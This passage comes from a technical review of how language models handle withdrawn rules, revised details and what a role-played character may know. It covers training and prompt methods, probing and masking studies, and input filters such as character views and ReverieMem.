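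Exact agreement is a strict standard, since one wrong setting makes the whole record wrong, but the empty list shows that the model wasn't tracking withdrawals at all. The result contrasts with the tests by Asai and colleagues, where writing one sentence about a pretended cutoff improved compliance. A single fixed date is much easier to write down correctly than a list of changing rules. A wrong record may also do harm, because the model reads it just before replying.

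### Training that improved the record and worsened the replies

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model in three stages, without human annotators or a stronger model. In the first, it learned to summarise a conversation as a record and to reply when given a correct record. In the second, it wrote both the record and the reply for each turn of new conversations. A program kept a turn only if the record was exactly right and the reply obeyed every active rule without relapsing. The model then trained on the 9,920 turns that passed. The third stage used preference training, which compares good replies with bad ones.

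The table shows the results for familiar conversations, which use only the 12 types of rule from training, and for held-out conversations, which use those 12 plus six that are new to the model.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Record correct, familiar (%) | Relapse, familiar | Relapse, held-out | Persistence, held-out | Success, held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no record | – | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.799 | 29.0 |
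| After the second stage | 91.6 | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.853 | 32.7 |
| After the third stage | 89.3 | 0.042 | 0.094 | 0.834 | 37.0 |

After two stages, the model wrote the correct record about 92% of the time on familiar types of rule, including withdrawn rules. But it acted on withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before.

The filtering of the examples explains much of this. Training on an example makes the model more likely to produce the text it contains. Every example contained a correct record, so the model practiced writing one directly. Every example also contained a reply without a relapse, but the filter had removed the replies that relapsed, so nothing in the training marked them as worse than other replies. The filter also removed the hardest cases. If all four attempts at a turn failed, most often because of a relapse, the program dropped the turn and ended the conversation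 there.

The examples gave the model plenty of practice in obeying rules, and a withdrawn rule remains in the prompt, in the message that first stated it. Another of Varshney and Yadav's tests supports this explanation. Training the model on single requests, with no withdrawals, also raised its held-out relapse, from 0.130 to 0.164.

### Learning from relapses

For the third stage, the program took two replies to the same conversation, one that relapsed and one that passed every check. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to reduce

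−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

Δ₊ is the rise in the good reply's log probability since the stage began, and Δ₋ is the same for the bad reply. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how much the difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋ counts. The expression gets smaller when the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one, so training now directly penalizes relapses. Do and colleagues' reward for simulated students included a similar penalty.

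The whole stage took 931 pairs and 59 weight updates. It cut relapse on familiar rules from 0.258 to 0.042 but barely changed the record's accuracy, so the improvement was in compliance, not tracking. On the held-out conversations, the record was completely right only half the time, but relapse was still lower than in the untrained model.

Varshney and Yadav varied the pairs to see what affected relapse. When they swapped the labels in half of the pairs, held-out relapse stayed at 0.242. Pairs in which the bad reply broke an active rule raised it to 0.284, which again suggests that practice in obeying rules makes withdrawn rules harder to drop. Relapse pairs alone lowered it to 0.142. The final version, with about 30% active-rule pairs and the rest relapse pairs, reached 0.094.

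The method also worked on other conversations and another model, though less well. With new wording for the user's messages, relapse was 0.168 for the untrained model, 0.268 after the second stage, and 0.134 after the third. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second stage hardly changed relapse (0.220, against 0.230 before training), and the third lowered it to 0.144.

Training made Llama worse at other tasks. Its score on IFEval, a test of single requests with checkable rules, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where rules accumulate over three turns and the user never withdraws one, its score at the last turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the untrained and trained models recovered nearly all of this loss and gave the highest rate of successful conversations, 41.3%, but relapse rose again to 0.152, about the level of the untrained model.

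A developer could build similar pairs for a speaker with a knowledge state, each with one reply that leaks and one that doesn't. But the rules in *StateWise* all concern format, and a program can check them exactly. Checking a reply for leaks is much harder, as the limits of word lists show.

### Records kept outside the model

A program can also keep the record and add it to the prompt. Varshney and Yadav tested this on the untrained Llama by putting the correct record before every user message. Listing only the active rules raised held-out persistence from 0.799 to 0.877 but didn't reduce relapse, which was 0.148. Adding the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow" raised relapse to 0.380, evidently because mentioning those rules made the model more likely to follow them.

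This suggests that a knowledge state should list only what the speaker knows. But the effect may depend on who writes the record. When the model was trained to write its own, leaving out the withdrawn rules didn't lower relapse.

The list of active rules still leaves the original instructions in the conversation. ReBIND, a system described in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026), removes them. It keeps a record of every rule and writes a new prompt containing only the task and the rules still in force. Withdrawn rules never reach the model, so this is a form of input filtering.

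Zhu tested it with 67 programming tasks. In each conversation, the user asks for several extra functions, whose bodies can be empty, and then cancels one of them. A program checks whether the finished code still defines the cancelled function. The model writes only one reply, at the end, so it has no earlier code of its own to copy.

When its prompt contained the original conversation, Qwen3-8B defined the cancelled function 1.1% of the time if the user had asked for two functions, 23.8% for five and 40.3% for eight. These figures come from conversations in which the user made other requests between asking for the last function and cancelling one. One reply defined the cancelled function and added the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". With ReBIND's rewritten prompt, there were no relapses in 2,968 replies.

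With the rewritten prompt, between 6.7% and 10.6% of the replies were in a format that the program couldn't read as code, and a finished task took about 1.5 times as many tokens. Checking the finished reply was nearly as effective as rewriting the prompt. The relapse rate was 25.0% when a checker that didn't know about the cancellation told the model to try again after errors, 2.5% when the checker had the full record, and zero with the rewritten prompt.

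Zhu also tried adding a one-sentence note about the cancellation to the original conversation. This lowered relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length made no difference. A note that gave a positive replacement for the cancelled rule lowered it to 4.7%. Mentioning a withdrawn rule made relapse worse in *StateWise*, but these results show that it doesn't always do so. The two studies used different models, tasks and forms of reminder, so it isn't clear which of these matters.

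### Measuring the influence of one rule

A reply can obey a rule without being influenced by it, since the model might have written the same thing anyway. Zhu measures a rule's influence as

B = P(obey | full prompt) − P(obey | prompt with the rule replaced).

Neutral text of the same length replaces the rule, so the rest of the prompt stays in the same position. If a model defines a function in 95% of replies when the rule asks for it and in 5% with the neutral text, the rule's influence is the difference, 0.90. If both figures are 95%, the model obeys the rule, but the influence is zero because it does the same without the rule. If both are 5%, the influence is zero because the model is ignoring the rule.

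Deleting the rule doesn't work as a substitute. In a small sample of ten rules, the two methods agreed no more than chance would predict. The measurement also takes many replies, about 21 per rule on average.

The method resembles the strict test for knowledge states, but it checks only one feature of the reply. It also can't show where in the model a rule has its effect, unlike causal tests that change outdated values in the model's activations.

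Two larger models never relapsed on Zhu's tasks, Qwen3-Max in 600 replies and Kimi-K2.7-Code in 594, so the rate for each is probably below about 0.5%. But leaving out an empty function is an easy request, and large models still have trouble with longer tasks that involve more complicated changes.

### Information revealed in pieces

The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which split 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take until he has 60. A simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one at a time.

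Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the user gave an instruction in pieces over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message as a list kept 95% of the original performance, so the new wording accounted for little of the loss. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the real details. The outdated information in these conversations was therefore the model's own guess, not something the user had withdrawn.

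Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. They measured a model's best performance by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting up the instruction lowered best performance by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. One successful test of a changing record is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will follow it.

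Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, and a single summary at the end raised it to 76.6. In both cases, the model's earlier attempts were still in the prompt.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models and found smaller losses in two newer ones. Splitting up the instruction lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o.

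They also replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the last reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied by task. The score rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where earlier drafts were presumably useful. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. Deleting everything a speaker has said is therefore a crude way to remove outdated beliefs.

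### Longer conversations and recent models

Models also have trouble with rules that remain in force. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user states up to three rules at different turns and never withdraws them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, obeyed every rule in only 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check. Tasks with more rules were harder, but conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns. Models broke early rules no more often than recent ones, so forgetting was not the main problem.

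Length did matter in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), where accuracy fell over 50 turns even with a single rule. When the user replaced the rule, accuracy returned to its original level and then fell faster than before. Mistakes may have built up because the models wrote all their own earlier replies, whereas *ComplexIF* supplied them ready-made. *SEQUOR* scores only the active rule, so a reply can pass while still following the old one.

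A failure often lasts beyond one turn. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with rules that the user added, changed and removed. On the turn after a failure, GPT-5 obeyed all the current rules only 29% of the time, and none of the other nine models did better. This may be partly because a combination of rules hard enough to cause one failure tends to cause another.

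Large models can also state a rule correctly while breaking it. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models develop research ideas within fixed limits and restate those limits along the way. According to one judge, four of the models restated a limit correctly but broke it in more than half of the conversations that put them under pressure. According to a second judge, six did, so the measured gap between restating a limit and following it depends on the judge.

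*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports the closest test to an updated knowledge state. Its simulated users reveal details gradually, revise them or switch to a related task. By the last turn, the request always matches a problem from an existing benchmark, so the benchmark's answer key still applies. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.5 solved when each kind of change happened twice.

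| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one complete request) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising a detail is the change most like Mara correcting Ilan's belief about the key, and it lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most four percentage points. The software score rose, but only by two problems out of 50. Switching tasks lowered scores more in maths and database queries, where the model had to keep some earlier details and drop others.

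Tack and colleagues also tested tracking separately, by asking GPT-5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions but 82% with two switches. They then gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the current request at every turn of the database conversations. This raised its score after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete request. The summary recovered two thirds of the loss, which suggests that tracking was the larger problem for this model, unlike for the trained Llama in *StateWise*. But the summary may also have helped with compliance, by putting the current request close to where the model's reply begins.

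## Measurements inside the model during a conversation

When a model acts on outdated information, its reply doesn't show whether the newer information was missing inside the model or present but unused. Researchers can investigate this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. This requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can do it with open-weight models but not with the proprietary models that hardly ever leaked in Zhang's experiments.

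### Probes and masking

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the conversation from activations. For a yes-or-no property, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one token and layer, w gives a weight to each of them, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers fit w and b on conversations for which they know the answer, then test the probe on others. If it can tell from h whether the user has asked for a particular price range, the activations contain that information.

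However, the model may not use the information a probe recovers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested some models that couldn't use a certain linguistic property for their task, and probes still recovered it reliably. A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. To check for this, researchers use control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*.

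A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from certain activations, but replacing those activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from activations that no longer affected the answer.

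To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. A transformer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one through an operation called attention. In masking, researchers block attention from all later positions to a few chosen words. (A decoding mask instead blocks tokens in the output.) If this changes the output much more than masking an irrelevant passage of the same length, the model was relying on those words. In a substitution test, researchers replace the activations at those words with activations from a conversation that contains a different word.

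### Booking details before and after a change

Dokme and Heck used these methods on eight models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The main tests used conversations about travel bookings. In these conversations, the model writes database queries such as "domain: restaurant; area: centre; pricerange: cheap". Fields such as the area are called slots, and their contents are called values.

Just before a model began its query, probes could tell fairly well which slots the user had filled. They scored 0.75 to 0.81 on a measure combining the share of reported slots that were right with the share of filled slots that they found. But their accuracy in identifying the exact values fell from between 96.1% and 99.3% at the point where the user stated them to between 18.2% and 31.3% three turns later, at the point of action.

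The high figures are partly trivial, because the probe reads the activations at the words that state the value. The low figures don't mean the model had lost the value, because accuracy at the next step rose to between 61.8% and 94.2% when the researchers wrote the slot's name into the query. The models apparently retrieved many values only once they had started on the slot. Even then, names and times remained hard for the probe to read, at least in Qwen-7B, the model for which Dokme and Heck give separate figures.

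They then looked at 304 cases in which a user changed a value. Given the old and new values to choose between, probes identified the old one at its original mention with 86.8% to 89.8% accuracy and the new one at its own mention with 88.5% to 94.1%. Both values were still represented in the model, but probes at the point of action could barely distinguish the current one from the old one. In constructed dialogues, they were right 51.0% to 59.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the probe was wrong about Llama-70B, the model still chose the current value 82% of the time, so it must have distinguished the two in some way the probe didn't detect.

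### One booking with two endings

For the main masking test, Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues from a template. In one possible pair, a user asks for a cheap restaurant, adds that it should be in the centre, and then says "On second thought, make it expensive instead." In the first version, the user then confirms the change. In the second, the user tells the system to ignore the change and keep the first price range. The word "cheap" appears at the same position in both versions, but it is outdated in the first and current in the second.

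The model's preference is log P(cheap) − log P(expensive). Across the eight models, masking the original value lowered this preference by an average of 14.66 when the value was current and 6.31 when it was outdated. This is equivalent to dividing the odds of "cheap" against "expensive" by about 2.3 million when the value was current and 550 when it was outdated. Some drop was inevitable in both cases because masking removes the only mention of "cheap", so the informative result is the difference between the two drops. The user's last remark greatly reduced the influence of the earlier word but didn't eliminate it.

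An old value can also keep influencing a model after the user changes it. In the conversations where users changed a value, all eight models at first depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. Those four may still have been relying on the new value, because the researchers masked only the first mention of each value, and the new one had often come up again by then.

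Dokme and Heck describe the process in three steps, which the restaurant booking illustrates:

1. **Append.** The model reads "cheap" and later "expensive". The second word adds to the information from the first without erasing it.
2. **Select.** The model has to work out from the user's last remark which of the two applies.
3. **Deploy.** The selected value has to appear in the query.

If the user has confirmed the change but the model writes only "domain: restaurant; area: centre", it has omitted the price range. The researchers used two measurements to classify such omissions. A probe estimates the probability that the price range is active. A program then writes "pricerange:" and compares the probabilities the model gives to "expensive" and to other values. The table shows how they classified omissions in simulated conversations, and how often the model gave the right value when a program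 added the missing slot's name to its query.

| Class | Measurements | Qwen-7B: cases | Repaired (%) | Llama-8B: cases | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The probe finds the slot inactive. | 230 | 47.8 | 152 | 12.5 |
| Binding | The slot is active, but the model prefers a wrong value. | 38 | 13.2 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Deployment | The slot is active and the model doesn't prefer a wrong value. | 197 | 93.4 | 72 | 48.6 |
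| Ambiguous | The measurements are unclear. | 222 | 55.4 | 113 | 13.3 |

The high repair rate for deployment failures is partly built into the method, because the researchers had already checked which value the model preferred after the slot's name. The classes help predict what will fix an error, but they don't prove that the model contains three separate mechanisms.

A separate test covered queries in which the model used an outdated value, the equivalent of relapse in experiments on withdrawn rules. Qwen-7B did this in 29 of the 753 cases where a value had changed, and Llama-8B in 121 of 884. Masking the outdated mention corrected 17 of the 28 Qwen errors that allowed a full comparison and 47 of the 121 Llama errors, while masking other passages corrected only 7% to 11%. Masking the outdated mention almost never made a correct answer wrong. Developers can't simply apply this as a repair,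 because the researchers used the correct answers to find the words to mask.

The user gave the model all the booking details to use, and the model only had to work out which were current. In the scene with Ilan and Mara, however, the newest information in the prompt at turn 3 is the forbidden fact. A model that learned to prefer the latest mention would therefore do better on bookings and worse at playing Ilan.

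### A controller that edits queries

Dokme and Heck also built a controller that uses the probe to correct queries without changing the model's weights or activations:

1. The model writes its query as usual.
2. The probe estimates the probability that each slot is active. The controller proposes adding a missing slot if this is above 0.70 and removing a slot from the query if it is below 0.50.
3. It cancels a removal if the user's latest statement about the slot supports keeping it.
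4. It fills an added slot with the latest value the user stated. It also replaces a value in the query if the user later gave a different one with a phrase that signals a change.
5. It checks that the new query is valid and otherwise keeps the original.

The researchers tested this with 1,000 simulated users on each of five models. The table gives average percentages. The last column shows the share of the model's correct queries that were still correct after the method was applied.

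| Method | Exactly correct queries | Successful tasks | Correct queries preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8 | 27.2 | 100 |
| Model first writes a full record, with ten examples in the prompt | 39.3 | 36.3 | 52.3 |
| Separately trained program writes a full record | 54.9 | 37.2 | 65.4 |
| Controller | 62.1 | 37.1 | 96.5 |
| Program builds the query from the true record | 98.3 | 42.3 | – |

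The controller nearly doubled the share of correct queries and took only 5 to 7 milliseconds per query on the two models timed. The gain in successful tasks was much smaller. Even with queries built from the true record, only 42.3% of tasks succeeded, so most of the failures had other causes.

Deleting invalid values, such as "Cambridge" as an area of town, doesn't require a probe and by itself raised the share of correct queries from 31.8% to 44.5%, about two fifths of the controller's gain. The probe also contributed. On logged conversations with Qwen-7B, the controller got 70.8% of queries right with the real probe readings and 58.6% with readings shuffled between conversations.

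The controller restored 83.3% of the slots missing because of deployment failures but only 13.1% of those missing because of binding failures. It has no access to the model's choice between values and applies simple rules to the user's words. These rules fail when a user accepts a suggestion by saying "book it", because the restaurant's name appears only in the system's message. On conversations written by people, the controller raised the share of correct queries from 16.8% to 32.6%.

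It would be hard to build the same thing for a character, because a line of dialogue has no fixed slots that a program can add or remove.

### Why old information stays

A transformer keeps old values partly because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing the user says later can change the activations at "cheap". A correction is added after the earlier text and doesn't replace it, whereas an ordinary program overwrites a variable when its value changes.

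This explains why the old value remains readable where the user stated it. As Dokme and Heck point out, it doesn't explain why the current values are so hard to read at the point of action. Nothing in the design prevents a model from collecting them there.

Mozer and colleagues describe a second difficulty, which arises because information only moves upwards through the layers. If a model settles the meaning of a word in its sixth layer, the first five layers can't use the result when they process later words.

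They illustrate this with Fred, who takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When a user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, it took the bank to be a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. They attribute the second answer to the lower layers connecting "bank" with "ATM" before the right meaning could have any effect. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

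Written reasoning gets around the problem because the lower layers can read it. In the number-guessing game, a version of Gemini 3 that wrote no reasoning answered that its number was lower than 41 and then that it was higher than 70. Writing the number down gives the model a definite value to refer to, though the model doesn't always use it. The extra text takes computation and space in the prompt. Because new text is appended, an outdated record stays in the prompt unless a program deletes it. Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as an inefficient workaround and favour designs that feed information from upper layers back to lower ones.

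Ordinary transformers do as well as they do largely because they can often look things up again instead of updating a state. They can also combine many updates at once. For example, a transformer can find out whether a list of 1,024 binary digits contains an odd number of ones in only ten layers, by combining neighbouring digits into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, instead of going through the list one digit at a time.

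### Tracking who can see what

The internal measurements closest to a knowledge state concern this kind of lookup. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. Each model had to say what one character believed a container held, or answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know.

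To see how Llama-3-70B found the answer "coffee" for one story, researchers ran it on a second story with the characters in reverse order and different drinks, where the answer was "tea". They then copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first. Copying them above layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so those layers already held the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the model evidently held only a pointer to the first or second drink. The pointer copied from the second story led to the first drink, which was beer in the original story.

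A similar experiment tested a sentence about whether one character could see what the other did. In the original story, the character couldn't, and the correct answer was "unknown". When the researchers replaced that sentence's activations with those of a sentence saying that the character could see, the model named the drink instead. This worked in layers 10 to 23. In later layers, they also had to replace the activations at the question and answer, because the information had already moved there.

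So these models have an internal process that takes account of who saw what, which updating Kₜ requires. But each experiment used only 80 stories, all with questions the model already answered correctly, so the results explain successful tracking but not failures. The questions also tested only tracking, not whether the models would stay within what the character knows when speaking as the character.

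### Two versions of the current year

A model may also contain more than one version of a fact that a knowledge state needs to control. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures in two ways what year a model treats as the present. One is to ask the model directly. The other is to have it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities of past forms like "was" with those of present and future forms like "is" and "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which the past forms are less probable. In 13 models without conversational training, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of their training text.

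Telling the model the current year changed the year it gave when asked much more than the year its grammar implied. The researchers trained OLMo2-1B on conversations that began with a statement of the current year, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked, it gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its grammar matched in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. When told that it was 1988, the model gave that year but still treated 2005 as the past. Newer and larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-9B always gave the stated year when asked, but its grammar matched in only 1.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B's grammar matched most often, in 53.3% of cases.

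Interventions suggest a reason. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year controlled the tense, and swapping it between two prompts changed the verb. The researchers found no such consistent location for the year that the model states when asked. Editing the weights could change either the year implied by the tense or the stated year, but each edit left the other almost unchanged.

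This matters for pretended knowledge cutoffs, because a model can repeat the pretended date correctly while its choice of words still depends on the real one. It might also help explain why forecasts still benefited from later knowledge after a cutoff instruction. But the experiment used short phrases, and nobody has shown that the process behind verb tense also affects forecasts.

### Characters who have died

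*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked inside models that were playing dead people. Four models played 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and were asked who was president of the United States at various times. A character shouldn't know about presidents who took office after the character died. Llama-3.1-8B abstained from 18.7% of questions about those presidents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 9.6%, and the other two from fewer than 3%. Some replies said the character didn't know and then answered anyway. One model, playing Marie Curie, said that it didn't know who the 46th president was, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

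The researchers then trained probes on Llama's activations to tell whether a person was dead or alive. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the model was prompted for information about the person and about 85% when it was prompted to be that person. Other probes, trained to tell whether a given year was before or after the person's death, were less accurate for years closer to the death. Bai and colleagues conclude that models fail to abstain because they don't represent death reliably.

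The figures don't fully support this. A probe accuracy of 85% can't explain why the model fails to abstain more than 80% of the time. Llama was right in 88.9% of cases when simply asked, in character, whether it was dead or alive. Most of the failures therefore seem more like the gap that *CHARM* measured between recognising a limit and abstaining. The prompt's instruction to output only the answer may also have contributed.

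A stricter prompt gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the year of the event. Llama's abstention rate on questions about events after the character's death rose by 75.5 percentage points. The accuracy of the answers it did give had already fallen from 100% to 92% in ordinary role-play, and it dropped by another 6.5 points under the stricter prompt.

Bai and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to a shift in the model's internal timeline. A probe that estimated the year from Llama's activations had a typical error of 2.6 years without a role and 10.8 years with one. But the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers would change, and another of their tests fits the explanation poorly. On questions about the dates of artworks, playing a role lowered Llama's accuracy from 85.0% to 38.6%, while the probe's typical error rose only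 from 7.3 to 7.7 years.

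## Systems that filter what the model sees

An outdated or forbidden fact in the prompt can affect the model's activations and therefore its reply. The most direct remedy is to keep the fact out of the prompt. In input filtering, a program stores everything that is true in the scene, works out what the speaker can access, and sends only that to the model that writes the reply. The model can then use any fact in the prompt without having to track or obey a limit on what the speaker knows. The program now has the difficult task of deciding correctly who knows what.

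### How the filter works

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, describe such a system for the party game Werewolf. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, who kill another player each night. By day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. One player, the seer, can check another player's role each night. A language model plays every part, and the filter works as follows:

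1. A game engine stores all the roles and events. No other part of the system has them during play.
2. Each event goes only to the players entitled to see it. Speeches, votes and deaths are public, but only the werewolves learn who their teammates are, and only the seer learns the result of a check.
3. Before a player's turn, another program collects the public events, that player's private events, the list of who is still alive, and the moves the player may make.
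4. It turns this into plain data, so that the model has no link back to the engine's own records.
5. The model replies, a program checks that the move is legal, and the engine records the result as a new event.

Gao and colleagues stress that code enforces this boundary, not an instruction. Because the model never receives the werewolves' names, it can't look them up, whereas it could ignore an instruction not to use them.

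The rule for who sees an event can be very short. *Agent Sociodrama* (2026), which simulates conversations in teams of models, defines V(a) as the set of observers of an action a. If the action is public, V(a) includes everyone, even when the speaker addresses one person. If it is private, V(a) contains only the speaker and the recipient. If the speaker stays silent, V(a) is empty.

In the scene with Ilan and Mara, only Mara observes the key being moved to the tin. Ilan's prompt at turn 3 therefore mentions the drawer, his departure and return, and the visitor's question, but not the tin. When Mara tells him about the tin at turn 4, the program stores her remark as an event that Ilan observed and adds it to his prompt like any other. The program can do this without interpreting the remark, because it only has to record who heard it.

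A language model can also do the filtering. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes two methods from 2024 for answering questions about story characters. SimToM cuts the story down to the events the character knows about, then answers from the shorter version. PercepToM works out who perceived each event, then what they believe as a result. These methods need no access records, but they depend on the model to apply the limit.

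### Filters run by a program and by the model

Zhang compared both kinds of filter. The one run by a program is called the character view. Events the character can access stay in the prompt, and the program replaces each of the others with whatever the character could still observe.

| Hidden event | What the character view contains |
|---|---|
| English speech that the character can't hear | Nothing |
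| Speech in a language the character doesn't know | The speaker says something in that language. |
| An action whose details the character can't see | The person appears to put something away. |
| A private message to someone else | The person visibly sends a message. |

Net use is the share of replies that used the hidden fact, corrected for guesses. Across the 11 open-weight models, the view lowered average net use from 60.7 percentage points to zero, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. In the four models that also chose where to search, switching the hidden place changed the characters' choices by at most 0.8 points with the view, compared with 49 to 63 points when the prompt contained the full scene.

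The design almost guarantees the zero, because the twin scenes now reach the model as the same prompt. Qwen3.5-9B had repeated the hidden remark when it played Mira Sen, but now it replied in both scenes that she hadn't received the latest findings yet. The result for permitted use is more informative, because a filter can easily remove too much.

Deleting the hidden event altogether removes even the part a character could have observed. Someone who saw Alex send a message should be able to say so, even without knowing what the message said. In the same four models, deletion also brought net use to zero, but characters mentioned the observable part of the event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

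Results varied much more when the model did the filtering. In one test, the prompt told the model to list only what the character could perceive and understand, then to answer from that list. This cut leaks by 64.7% on average and lowered the use of permitted information by two points. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, kept the secret out of their lists and leaked almost nothing afterwards. But once the secret is in the list, the model treats it as something the character knows. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53%. Six models listed unheard speech as something the character had heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

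In another test, six models rewrote the scene from the character's point of view before replying. The table gives net use in percentage points and then permitted use in per cent.

| Hidden event | Full scene | Filtered by the model | Character view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2 / 89.7 | 47.7 / 93.5 | 0.1 / 89.0 |
| Foreign speech | 31.0 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | −0.1 / 87.8 |
| Hidden action | 45.7 / 79.3 | 22.2 / 81.5 | −0.1 / 80.5 |
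| Private message | 56.8 / 94.2 | 4.8 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

The models left in most of the unheard speech. They removed nearly all the foreign speech and private messages, but often removed them even when the character was entitled to them. Zhang recommends the list as a fallback when a system has no access records, if something checks the list for forbidden facts. That check needs the information the system lacks, so the fallback is best suited to cases where a person can review the list.

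### Facts tagged with who may know them

Each of Zhang's scenes contains one event, and the access record is correct by construction. A novel contains thousands of facts, and the text seldom states who knows them. Tang and colleagues built ReverieMem for this case. A language model extracted 12,468 facts from eight novels. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object, a cause if the novel gives one, and a list of the characters who may know it. When the system plays a character, it can search only the facts that list that character.

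A character can get into V(f) by four routes:

- **Direct experience.** In *A Study in Scarlet*, Stangerson knows that Drebber went to Euston Station because he travelled there with him.
- **Observation.** Jefferson Hope knows the same fact because he followed the two men.
- **Organisational sharing.** In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, members of the Reform Club can know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there.
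- **Common knowledge.** Tom Sawyer and his friends know that summer evenings are long.

Organisational sharing and common knowledge don't require a scene in which the character learns the fact, so identifying them takes more judgment. Tang and colleagues checked the model's tags against the novels and removed or corrected doubtful ones.

ReverieMem also keeps a scene memory for each character, with first-person summaries of the scenes in which the character was present. The model writes each summary without seeing later parts of the book. To answer a question, the system finds relevant scenes, identifies which detail is missing, and searches the character's permitted facts for it. It repeats this until it has enough information or reaches a limit, then writes the reply.

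Tang and colleagues tested the system on their novel-based benchmark, which has 2,442 questions about things the character could know and 1,944 about things the character couldn't. In *Dracula*, for example, Dr Seward can say where his escaped patient went, because he found him there. But he should decline to say whom Lucy was imitating in private, since she mentioned it only in her diary.

ReverieMem answered 68.1% of the first group correctly (recall) and declined 81.2% of the second (refusal). The overall score is a harmonic mean, weighted by the number of questions:

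score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recall and refusal questions and a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 4,386 / (2,442/0.681 + 1,944/0.812) = 4,386 / (3,586 + 2,394), or 73.3%.

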